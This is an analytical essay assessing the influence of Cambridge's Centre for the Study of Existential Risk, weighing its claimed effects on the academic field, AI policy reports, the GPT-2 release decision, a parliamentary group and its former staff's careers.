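# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: an assessment of its influence and track record

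## What is CSER, and did it make existential risk an academic subject?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of Cambridge University. Its staff study dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, including engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most researchers in the field use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. "Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term for a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. CSER works on both.

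Huw Price, a Cambridge professor of philosophy, founded the centre in November 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a 2021 account of the centre's achievements, lists April 2015 as the start date of its first new researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also served as executive director. Shahar Avin followed that September. Any influence CSER had before 2015 therefore came mostly through its founders' reputations and contacts.

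CSER's leadership has changed quickly in recent years. Ó hÉigeartaigh was interim director until July 2023, when Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over (CSER, 2023). CSER's job advert, *Director (Fixed term)*, shows that the centre was looking for a successor by November 2024 because Connelly was leaving for a vice-deanship at Columbia. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's staff profile, *Sonja Amadae*. Amadae still held the post in May 2026, according to a University of Cambridge news item, *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. CSER is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

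### Activity, uptake and outcomes

A research centre's activity, such as holding workshops, publishing papers and hosting visitors, is easy to count. Uptake occurs when people outside the centre use its work, for example by assigning a paper on a course or citing a report in a committee. Changed outcomes are rarer and harder to prove, because they require showing that a university would not have opened a degree, or a government would not have altered a rule, without the centre's work. For CSER, there is much less evidence of uptake than of activity, and even less of changed outcomes.

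An organisation's part in a change can be measured by attribution or by counterfactual impact. Attribution is the share of the outside work that the organisation did. Counterfactual impact is the probability that the change would not have happened without it. Suppose ten organisations campaign for a reform, do equal amounts of work and are all necessary for it to succeed. Each has an attribution of 10% and a counterfactual impact of 100%. The attributions add up to 100% and the counterfactual impacts to 1,000%. The second total can exceed 100% because each figure is for the absence of a different organisation.

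If the reform could have gone through with any nine of the ten organisations, each would still have done a tenth of the work, but the counterfactual impact of each would be zero. So the claim "without CSER this would not exist" can be true even if CSER did a small part of the work, and an organisation can work very hard without making any difference.

Most of the claims for CSER's influence come from one document, the 2021 account already mentioned, which is an impact case study written for the Research Excellence Framework (REF). In the REF, expert panels periodically grade the research of UK universities, and public funding depends on the grades. Each university submits impact case studies, which are short accounts of how its research changed something outside academia. The university chooses the cases, writes the text and picks the witnesses. CSER's case study lists twelve items of supporting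 evidence, six of them testimonials, and the form has no section for rival explanations or failures.

The wording of the REF case study reflects the pressures of the exercise. Cambridge entered CSER under philosophy, and so it asserts that all the impact "was made possible thanks to the research conducted by CSER philosophers". Yet one of its main examples is a 2014 workshop at the Vatican co-organised by Partha Dasgupta, an economist. The case study also credits CSER's "research and lobbying activity" with getting governments and companies to act on existential risk. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a shorter version for the public, makes much the same claim but omits the word "lobbying". None of this makes the claims false, but a REF case study is best read like a grant application, in which the facts are usually right and the causal claims tend to be overstated.

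### Conferences, a special issue and a textbook

The case study lists two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors as CSER's contribution to building a field. That is a respectable amount for a centre whose first researchers had been in post for about five years. The University of Cambridge also reports that many new research centres outside academia consulted CSER while working out their own remit, and it names three organisations.

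Of the three, only the Future of Life Institute fits that description well. It is a Boston organisation that began in 2014, and its co-founder and president supplied a testimonial. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was already established, and CSER researchers only contributed to its collaboration with a biosecurity group at a Cambridge college. The Global Challenges Foundation dates from 2012, the same year as CSER, and the evidence for including it is a commission for two reports in 2019.

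Tallinn co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute. The institute helped to pay for CSER's first conference, and its later grant page, *University of Cambridge*, records a recommended $1 million for CSER and credits the institute's support with funding a five-year director's post. The two organisations surely influenced each other. But the institute's praise is poor evidence that CSER persuaded anyone who wasn't already convinced, because the two share a founder and the institute has helped to fund CSER.

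The academic publications are better evidence, since they had to pass peer review. In 2018 the journal *Futures* ran a special issue on catastrophic and existential risk, edited by Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science then at the centre. It held fifteen papers, many of which, according to CSER, began as talks at the 2016 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, the introduction by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes an attempt to move away from single "knock-out" events such as asteroid strikes. Avin and colleagues proposed sorting catastrophes by which critical system fails and how the failure spreads, so that researchers could spot weaknesses common to several threats. Another paper dealt with "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines slowly through many entangled failures. In keeping with academic practice, the issue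 also included criticism of the community's own main concern. Researchers attached to the Human Brain Project argued that speculation about general AI was premature and drew attention from more pressing problems.

Others brought the subject to *Futures* before CSER did, however. The journal published a special issue on human extinction in 2009 and another in 2015, with eleven articles on how to reduce such threats, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*. In their editorial for the second issue, Baum and Tonn (2015) described researchers as increasingly studying these threats "as one integrated field". CSER's first researcher had then been in post for about six months.

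A textbook followed, *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). Its subtitle calls it an introduction to existential risk studies, and it is free to read under an open licence. Having an introductory textbook makes existential risk look more like an academic subject. But Rees co-founded CSER and SJ Beard works there, so the book shows only that the centre could supply a syllabus. Evidence of demand would be lecturers elsewhere teaching from it.

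The most solid result of these years may be another research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER launched it as a spin-off in 2016, with Price as its head, to study the nature, ethics and impact of AI. It is still running ten years later, in the same institute as CSER, so there was a lasting change at least within Cambridge. It is hard to tell how much credit belongs to CSER as an organisation and how much to Price, who led the founding of both centres and might have raised the money without CSER.

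### How TERRA finds the literature

An academic subject should have an identifiable literature. CSER tried to identify the papers on existential risk with the Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography that volunteers and a machine-learning program compile together. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues describe the method in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (*Futures*, 2020).

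The process starts with a keyword search of Scopus, a large database of academic articles. The team took its search terms from an older bibliography, checked which of that bibliography's papers the search missed, and added words to catch them. Terms such as "doomsday" and "end of the world" also return many irrelevant papers, so volunteers sort the results on a website, where they see titles and abstracts in random order and label each one relevant or irrelevant. To count as relevant, a paper must deal explicitly with a risk of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a catastrophe with roughly ten million deaths or more. An estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone qualifies, but a study of the geological traces of an old asteroid impact does not.

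By the end of August 2018 the database held 12,635 publications, and 51 people had assessed 10,001 of them. At least one person judged 2,313 of those (23%) relevant.

The team then used the labels to train a classifier, a program that predicts the label a human would give. They fed the first 200 words of each abstract into a neural network, using 80% of the labelled abstracts for training and the other 20% for testing. The network estimates the probability that a new abstract is relevant, and the user chooses how high that must be for a paper to make the list. This choice trades recall, the share of relevant papers that the program finds, against precision, the share of its picks that are relevant. On the most inclusive setting, recall was about 96% and precision about 24%. Applied to 2,758 papers that nobody had yet read, that setting picked 1,258, of which perhaps 305 were relevant. The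 strictest setting picked only 243, about half of them relevant, and missed half of the relevant papers. Each month the program searches again and emails its picks to the volunteers, and a paper enters the bibliography only after a human has looked at it.

CSER's website *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* still offers other scholars monthly updates, in a series that goes back to June 2019. Of the 19 people who had assessed 500 papers or more, 11 came from outside CSER. The centre has since found that volunteers tend to be too lenient, and its *Key concepts* describes removing some false positives by hand.

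The results are less encouraging as evidence of a coherent discipline. At least two people assessed 5,961 of the papers. At least one person judged 1,722 of these relevant, but two people did so for only 628. Among the papers with at least one vote in favour, Shackelford and colleagues put the average agreement at 56%, so for each person who thought a paper was relevant, roughly one thought it was not. Agreement was highest for biotechnology, at 74%. The volunteers were self-selected and many were not specialists, so some of the disagreement may come from inexperience. Even so, people interested enough in the subject to screen abstracts without pay could not agree on its boundaries.

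The same data give a rough picture of growth between 1978 and 2017. The number of papers that matched the search terms climbed steeply, while the number of relevant ones climbed more slowly, so their share fell. The paper describes the rise as exponential, though the fitted curves are quadratic. It also mentions an apparent surge in publications after 2000 and a drop after 2010, which are hard to reconcile with the smooth curves. None of this is evidence of a CSER effect, because the surge came before the centre existed and the series stops less than three years after its first research hire.

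A later count, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), covers more years. They describe it as the first systematic bibliometric analysis, or statistical study of publications, in the field. It covers 3,437 documents, in ten clusters that roughly follow the major risks. They report considerable growth over two decades, which puts the start around 2005, seven years before CSER's founding. They also report a heavy concentration in the United States and Britain and a small group of prolific authors. Two of the paper's nine authors, Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram, also worked on TERRA at CSER. The centre has done much of the measuring of its own field, which is a contribution to the field but also a reason to want a count by somebody else.

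### Who else built the field

Several other causes could have produced the same growth. The oldest institution among them is the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in 2024. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks gave the field its central definition, and his institute had existed for ten years by the time CSER had researchers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, began in 2011.

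A cluster of new bodies then appeared between 2012 and 2016. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh list CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, a Global Survivability institute at Kyoto University in 2013, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and a law and governance group at Freiburg in 2016, plus courses or workshops at Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard. New bodies that appear within a year or two of each other usually have a common cause, so CSER looks at least as much like a member of the cluster as like an example that other universities followed.

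CSER's own textbook contains an obvious candidate for that cause in the AI part of the field. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a chapter on the history of AI safety, divides that history into three eras. The last begins shortly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk. According to the chapter, talent and money were drawn in by the book together with the advance of deep learning from 2012 onwards, which produced programs that mastered image recognition, Atari games and then Go. Progress in AI also gave researchers working systems to experiment on, where earlier writers had mostly theorised. All of this would have happened without CSER.

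The explanation works less well for the rest of the subject. The 2018 special issue also had papers on supervolcanoes, ecosystem collapse and the representation of future generations in Parliament, and better neural networks do not explain why people wrote about those. If CSER had a large counterfactual impact on the field, it was most likely in keeping existential risk studies broader than AI and in giving them a second home at an old university, with a former president of the Royal Society among the founders. Even in this it was not alone, since two universities in Gothenburg ran a two-month guest programme on existential risk, with daily seminars, in the autumn of 2017. More than six years after CSER's founding, *Guest Editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019), which introduced a journal issue on the subject and was co-written by CSER senior researcher Catherine Rhodes, stated that the study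 of existential risk was not yet an established academic discipline in its own right.

There are signs of wider acceptance since then. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned researchers from CSER to write a basic introduction to the subject (Sundaram and Mani 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*) to help them prepare a briefing note. Neither body belongs to the small circle of donors and institutes around CSER's founders, so the commission is stronger evidence of acceptance than the Future of Life Institute's testimonial.

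### Posts and degrees

A field that depends on grants can disappear when its donors stop funding it. A university gives firmer evidence that it has accepted a subject when it pays for permanent posts and offers a degree in it.

Cambridge has been cautious about committing to permanent posts at CSER. The five-year directorship depended on support from the Future of Life Institute, and Connelly left about a year and a half into it. The advert for a successor offered an initial term of one year. In it CSER, by then twelve years old, said the interim period would allow time to make the case for a permanent position, "conditional on the success of CSER's new MPhil", and listed securing the centre's long-term place in the university among the director's duties. Amadae has stayed beyond that first year. More recently the university advertised for an assistant professor to join CSER and teach on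 the MPhil, also for a fixed term.

The MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a master's degree at the University of Cambridge, is the best evidence that CSER has turned existential risk into something a university teaches. The word "existential" appears in the course description but not in the title. The university is taking applications until 8 December 2026 for entry in October 2027. Students learn the concepts and methods of the field, how research reaches policy, and what the university calls "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices". There is now a PhD under the same name, for which the university points applicants to CSER's network of supervisors and collaborators. A degree programme has examiners, admissions rules and a yearly intake, and it does not lapse when one donor's grant runs out. It is hard to see who else at Cambridge would have set this one up, so the case that CSER made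 a difference is stronger here than anywhere in the wider field.

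## Did CSER's reports and parliamentary work change policy?

CSER's claims about AI policy rest mostly on one report. In February 2017 the centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute organised a workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later 26 authors from more than a dozen institutions published the results as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report described how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI within about five years. Its examples included automated spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to each victim), attacks by swarms of small drones, and faked video.

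The authors' names appear in order of contribution. Miles Brundage of Oxford comes first, CSER's Shahar Avin second and Jack Clark of OpenAI third. Of the 26 authors, seven worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, four at CSER and three at OpenAI. The REF case study lists the institute, but not OpenAI, as a partner. The omission is awkward because OpenAI is also the case study's main example of an organisation that the report influenced.

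The four main recommendations are very general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should consider how people might misuse their work, and warn those affected when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and a wider range of experts should join the discussion. Almost any sensible AI policy since 2018 would be consistent with this advice, so its influence is hard to trace. The more distinctive ideas are in a list of topics for further study. One is pre-publication risk assessment, which means checking how dangerous a result could be before deciding how much of it to publish.

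### OpenAI and GPT-2

The University of Cambridge claims that in early 2019 OpenAI "delayed publication of some of its results in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The results concerned GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted as a model learns). On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model, its training data and its training code, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

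In May the company began what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to see how people used them. It also shared the biggest versions early with selected partners. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists among them a group at the University of Oregon testing the model for bias and one at the University of Texas at Austin studying how to detect its output. The company released the full model that November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the experience, recommended better coordination between developers on responsible publication.

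The dates fit Cambridge's claim, but "recommendation" is too strong a word. In the summary of the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues call for new norms on openness, "starting with" pre-publication risk assessment. But in the body, they only ask whether some types of research should go through such an assessment or whether that would be premature, and they say they want to foster discussion rather than propose a specific solution.

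*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's statement announcing the decision, quotes the company's own precedent, the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what OpenAI published. The statement also points to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long experience of the problem, as the 2018 report had done. The two documents overlap because three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 statement, Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the report. Two more of the report's co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the statement. The statement lists nobody from CSER as a writer or commenter.

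The thinking behind the report probably affected the GPT-2 decision, but it could have reached OpenAI through people who worked there. CSER helped to convene the workshop and write the report, which may have sharpened those people's ideas. It seems much less likely that OpenAI would have released the full model at once without CSER's involvement. Cambridge's evidence on this point is a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profits, not from anyone at OpenAI. The programme lead is better placed to support a smaller claim, that CSER staff later helped the Partnership to develop guidance on publication norms.

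Today the leading American AI companies sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves private. They have good commercial reasons to do this, whatever they think about misuse. Brundage and colleagues had already warned companies in 2018 against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real concern was competition.

### Citations and submissions

Cambridge also cites two official documents that refer to the report. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, refers to it in a footnote about spear phishing, in a passage that imagines a day in the life of someone surrounded by AI. The committee had finished hearing witnesses in December 2017, two months before the report came out, and had 223 written submissions to draw on.

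The Lords document contains a better example of influence, which is missing from the REF case study. In November 2017 the committee visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSER's spin-off. Researchers there suggested that about 1% of AI research on high-risk applications should stay unpublished. The peers put this to two security experts, who preferred guidelines to rules. The committee then recommended that universities and research councils fund AI projects only if the applicants had shown how they would prevent misuse. The recommendation was weaker than the Cambridge researchers wanted, but the peers took up the problem the researchers had raised. Some of the credit may belong to CSER, since Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at both centres.

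The American citation is also a footnote. Cambridge describes the source as a report from US government departments, but it came from one of the joint teams of government analysts and company staff in the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, and it is not departmental policy. ASIS International's *2018 Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program* (2018), a notice from an association of security professionals, counts nine teams and 110 participants that year.

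Cambridge claims that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, through two written submissions and long discussions with the Commission's expert group. Its supporting evidence is a copy of the advice, which doesn't show that the Commission followed it. CSER had already told its management board in 2019 that comments by Haydn Belfield and Avin "helped influence the EU's Ethics Guidelines, affecting behaviour across Europe". One could test that claim by comparing the draft guidelines with the final ones, finding the changes that CSER had asked for, and checking whether other respondents had asked for them too.

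CSER has slightly better evidence of influence at the United Nations. A UN panel on digital cooperation received more than 150 submissions and chose five to highlight at an online meeting, one of them by researchers from CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. People outside CSER therefore judged the advice worth hearing, but this does not show that it changed the panel's conclusions.

CSER defines policy impact so broadly that nearly every meeting with an official counts, which helps to explain the gap between its claims and its evidence. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for the centre's researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, lists indicators that range from learning new skills to creating a bill in Parliament.

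### Later AI reports

The centre's researchers have since contributed to more specific proposals, some of which resemble later policies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin, Belfield and colleagues, proposed ways for AI developers to prove their safety claims to outsiders, including independent audits, "red teams" that attack a system to find its faults, rewards for people who report safety problems, and a shared record of incidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. But these practices have long been used in computer security, and European lawmakers could have taken them from there.

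*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Clark and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at CSER and its spin-off, argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, does part of this. However, the GPT-2 statement that Clark co-wrote in 2019 had already urged governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress, so Clark held the core of the idea before writing the paper with Whittlestone.

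The dates make it harder to credit *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with changing policy. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued that governments could regulate AI through the chips used to train it, because chips are easier to detect and count than data or software. They proposed, among other measures, requiring companies to report large-scale use of computing power. The paper came out in February 2024, but in October 2023 President Biden had already ordered companies to report their largest training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper may have helped to explain and defend the approach, but it cannot have caused the order. The 2018 report had raised the idea of monitoring hardware, but only as a research question.

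### Who created the parliamentary group?

CSER's parliamentary work is much better documented, thanks to the staff of the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. APPGs are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject. They have no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies pay for many of the active ones.

The idea came from a paper by Natalie Jones and colleagues in the 2018 special issue of *Futures*. Jones was then a Cambridge PhD student and a CSER research affiliate, and CSER staff supervised the work. The paper argued that better representation of future generations would reduce existential risk, and proposed an APPG as a first step towards cross-party support.

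Accounts differ on who created the APPG for Future Generations. The REF case study says CSER researchers created it on the basis of this paper. The group's impact report for 2019–20 says Cambridge students set it up in October 2017 with CSER's support, and that students and volunteers ran it until March 2019. CSER's 2019 board report also credits students, "mentored by CSER researchers", while the group's *About the Secretariat* page gives CSER "a key role". These accounts are partly compatible, since Jones was both a student and a CSER affiliate, but the case study gives CSER more credit than its own board report did two years earlier.

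Cambridge supports its account with a testimonial from a coordinator of the APPG, who wrote that the group would not exist without CSER's research. CSER's board report names Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon as the group's coordinators. Both were CSER research affiliates, and both were chosen in late 2018, a year after the group was founded. If either wrote the testimonial, its claim about the group's origin is second-hand. The claim is still plausible, because the founders took the proposal from a paper that CSER had supervised, and CSER hosted the secretariat in the group's first year.

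### The Lords inquiry into risk planning

Under Hilton and Baylon the APPG grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021. It cost about £100,000 over those 28 months. Its first success came in spring 2020, when the House of Lords agreed to set up a year-long committee on how Britain assesses and manages risk, one of only three such inquiries that year. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, had asked for it with the support of 16 other members of the APPG. The secretariat believed nobody else was calling for a general inquiry into risk, because attention was on the pandemic.

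CSER then submitted evidence to the committee it had helped create. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues urged it to look beyond single hazards. They recommended the classification of catastrophes from the 2018 special issue of *Futures*. In one example, a pandemic, the critical system is the human body, the damage spreads through transport networks, and detection is too slow to stop it. They recommended regular horizon-scanning across different kinds of risk, risk assessment early in defence procurement, and international limits on military AI, especially near nuclear weapons. They also argued that global injustice makes catastrophes more likely.

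Hilton and Baylon, CSER affiliates with separate funding, wrote the APPG a paper on the government's risk planning. They launched it in February 2021 to an audience that included 32 parliamentarians and senior civil servants. The next month the government committed to reviewing how it assessed risks.

In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, written more than four years after these events, Hilton (2025) reports that the government responded positively to many of the Lords committee's suggestions, and describes the changes since then as incremental. The government now assesses some risks over five years instead of two and relies less on "reasonable worst-case scenarios". The APPG had raised both points in its paper, but CSER had raised neither in its submission. Hilton found minimal progress on accountability and no public change to the rules on spending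 for long-term resilience. The public risk register still omitted very unlikely disasters, such as a supervolcano eruption, as well as AI risk, although the government treated AI risk as real elsewhere.

Hilton also revised the estimates that the APPG for Future Generations published in 2021. The estimates use the group's share of the outside work on a change (attribution), the chance that the change depended on the group (counterfactual impact), and a rating of how much the change matters.

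| Policy change | Estimate made in | Importance | Attribution | Counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk assessment | 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| UK risk assessment, with the Lords committee | 2025 | Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for a future generations commissioner | 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Scottish plans for a future generations commissioner | 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

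The attribution for risk assessment fell because other organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had also worked to get the recommendations adopted. The 67% comes from sensible reasoning in 2021. Before writing their paper, the secretariat would have put the chance of a review without it at under 10%. They then succeeded so easily that they suspected officials had already been planning something similar, so they raised their estimate to about a third.

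In Scotland the APPG had helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, to draft a resolution for the party's conference, and the party put much of the resolution into its 2021 election manifesto. The Scottish government then planned to appoint a commissioner for future generations. By December 2025 it had held consultations but not created the post, and Hilton thought a member's bill on the subject was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. Hilton cut the attribution by more than half because other organisations had kept campaigning. The unchanged 95% still looks too high, because Wales already had a commissioner for Scotland to copy, and groups willing to campaign for years might well have raised the idea themselves.

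All these figures are an insider's estimates. Hilton ran the secretariat and wrote the review partly for its funders, although publicly lowering one's own scores is a good sign. Charity evaluators offer some support. Giving What We Can used to recommend the group, according to its *APPG for Future Generations* page, after Founders Pledge found preliminary evidence that the group had affected policy.

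More importantly, the figures are for the APPG, not CSER. CSER's share of the credit must be well below 50%, because the secretariat did most of the APPG's work and other donors paid for it. CSER's counterfactual impact could be larger. If, for illustration, there was an even chance that nobody would have founded such a group without CSER, then CSER would have had roughly a one-in-three chance (half of 67%) of being necessary for the changes to risk assessment, before counting what Rees did personally. A figure of this size would make the APPG one of CSER's better results.

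Baylon was running the APPG alone when a family emergency interrupted the work in early 2024, and there was no money for a replacement. The group came off Parliament's register that March but was back on it and holding events by November 2025. Cambridge had presented the group's inquiry into long-term policymaking in the case study as a sign of its effect. The inquiry reached a near-final draft but was still unpublished at the end of 2025.

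### Lord Bird's bill

Cambridge's boldest claim about CSER's influence in Parliament concerns Lord Bird's Future Generations Bill. Bird, a crossbench peer who founded *The Big Issue* magazine, co-chaired the APPG. His bill would have created a UK commissioner for future generations and required ministers to assess the long-term effects of their policies. CSER researchers advised on the drafting, and according to Cambridge, Bird confirmed that neither the campaign nor the draft bill would exist without the centre's work.

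Bird is well placed to know where the idea came from, but another obvious source was the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which Wales passed in 2015. The APPG's report for 2019–20 also records that Bird already had plans for a bill by March 2019, when Bird visited CSER to discuss the launch, and credits much of the campaign's progress to Bird's office.

This was a private member's bill, although CSER's guide for researchers covers the episode under the heading "Creating a UK Government Bill". In March 2020 the government declined to support it as drafted. Bird introduced a new version in May 2021, which came first in the Lords ballot for debating time and had reached committee stage by that autumn. The APPG's staff noted at the time that such bills are mostly used for campaigning and rarely become law, and Bird's bill did not become law.

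## Where did CSER's people go, and how much credit does it deserve?

A research centre can also have influence through staff who move on to jobs where they make decisions or advise the people who do. But the people who probably carried ideas from the 2018 report on malicious use into OpenAI were not on CSER's staff. The best-documented moves from CSER are into think tanks and government rather than AI companies.

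### Staff, affiliates and visitors

Many people connected with CSER have never worked there. In early 2025 CSER listed 18 staff, including administrators, along with 26 research affiliates and 29 alumni. Affiliates often already have careers elsewhere. One of them, Allan Dafoe, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI. That is an influential job at a leading AI company, but CSER can't take much credit for it. Nor can it take much credit for the careers of two other affiliates, Sophie Dannreuther, who co-founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), and James Ginns, whom CLTR's *Our Team* lists as its head of risk management policy.

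Some affiliates moved in the other direction. Amadae was an affiliate before becoming CSER's director. Charlotte Hammer, also a former affiliate, is now an assistant professor in global risk and resilience who specialises in health security.

Staff lists are a poor guide to who works where. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) lists CSER's members on a page titled *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. In November 2025 the page still listed Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director and Luke Kemp and John Burden as researchers, although CSER had moved all three to its alumni list by the start of 2025. By August 2026 CSaP had added Hammer's new title but had not removed Kemp or Burden, so an update to one entry doesn't mean the rest of a page is current.

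The word "alumni" can also mislead, because many of the people listed still have ties to CSER. Of the 29 alumni, 20 are still research affiliates. Ó hÉigeartaigh is on the list but has stayed at Cambridge to direct the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* describes as a joint programme of CSER and the Leverhulme Centre.

### Jess Whittlestone

The clearest case of someone taking work from CSER into policy is Jess Whittlestone, who was a senior research associate at the centre and deputy director of the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. In late 2021 CLTR announced that she would become its head of AI policy the following March. She was one of CLTR's first two hires, and the organisation expected to have six staff by the summer of 2022.

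By 2023 Whittlestone was spending much of her time advising British officials on AI policy, as the government prepared to host an international AI summit that autumn. TIME's profile of her that year also reports that she had taken part in unofficial diplomacy with Chinese AI researchers. She was still at CLTR in April 2026, as a senior adviser, according to GovAI.

There is good evidence that Whittlestone brought the same concerns to both jobs. In an interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), she argued, as in her paper with Clark, that governments may need to monitor AI more closely because its developers know far more about it than governments do. She was also mapping how AI could do extreme harm without becoming more intelligent than people. Two years later she told TIME that the summit should go beyond voluntary promises from companies towards "meaningful accountability", and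 that British policy was neglecting diffuse harms such as inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power.

But Whittlestone's interest in AI policy began before she came to Cambridge. During her doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick, she worked part-time for a year at the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy. Several of her projects there involved advising government departments on data science and machine learning, and she noticed that officials were keen to use these tools without really understanding what they could do. By early 2018 she was already convinced that AI would have enormous effects on society, and she applied for a research post in AI policy. The post was at the Leverhulme Centre, not CSER, though she later worked across both.

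CSER does deserve some indirect credit for that job, because it launched the Leverhulme Centre. It may also have helped Whittlestone get her next one, at CLTR. While at Cambridge, she and her CSER colleague Haydn Belfield co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. CSER's *Haydn Belfield* page lists both founders of CLTR as co-authors, so Whittlestone had already worked with her future employers. But the report's first author is Toby Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so it is not clear that CSER introduced them.

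Cambridge seems to have made a large difference to Whittlestone's knowledge of AI and her contacts in the field, but a smaller difference to her decision to work on AI. It is probably impossible to tell how much of this was due to CSER rather than the Leverhulme Centre.

### Shahar Avin and Matthijs Maas

Shahar Avin, one of CSER's first researchers, went to work for the British government on secondment in 2024. That May the government announced grants for research on "systemic" AI safety, which covers protection against dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. CSER reported that Avin would join the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and lead the grant programme with Christopher Summerfield, the institute's research director.

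Avin has not left Cambridge for good. CSER's list from early 2025 gives his title as senior research associate. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin*, a staff page from 2026, lists him as an assistant research professor at CSER. The new title suggests that someone updated the entry after the secondment began.

The grants programme suited Avin partly because of his work at CSER. Its topics were close to those of the 2018 report on malicious use, of which he was a lead author. It also suited him because his doctoral thesis, finished before he joined CSER, was about how governments should allocate public money to scientific projects. CSER's *Shahar Avin* records that he had also worked as a software engineer. An official looking for someone to design a grants scheme for AI research might have wanted Avin even if he had never worked at CSER, though he might not then have been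 known as an expert on AI risk.

Matthijs Maas is a more straightforward case, because he moved from CSER to another organisation and continued much the same work. He was a research associate at CSER by 2021. According to CSER's *Matthijs Maas*, he studied how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, how AI might change international law, and when countries have chosen to hold back a technology. He then became head of AI research at the Legal Priorities Project, now called the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI).

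Maas is still at LawAI, as a senior research fellow. His LawAI profile, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, lists his recent work there, including *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a book that Oxford University Press published in September 2025, and a December 2025 article on "treaty-following AI". An earlier version of the profile, *Dr Matthijs Maas*, also lists his service on a global commission on military AI and in a network of experts consulted by the United Nations' advisory body on AI. These subjects closely match his work at CSER. However, Maas came to CSER with a doctorate in law from Copenhagen and experience at a security think tank and a Dutch embassy. CSER probably gave him time to develop this research and may have turned his attention towards catastrophic risk, but his background already pointed towards international law and security.

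### Jaime Sevilla and other visitors

Epoch AI is the most prominent organisation that anyone on CSER's lists has founded since spending time there. It is a research institute that measures and forecasts trends in AI, such as the growth in the computing power used to train models. Jaime Sevilla, its co-founder and chief executive, was never on CSER's staff. In early 2020 CSER described him as a visitor until April who was working on forecasting the impact of new technologies, including AI and quantum computing.

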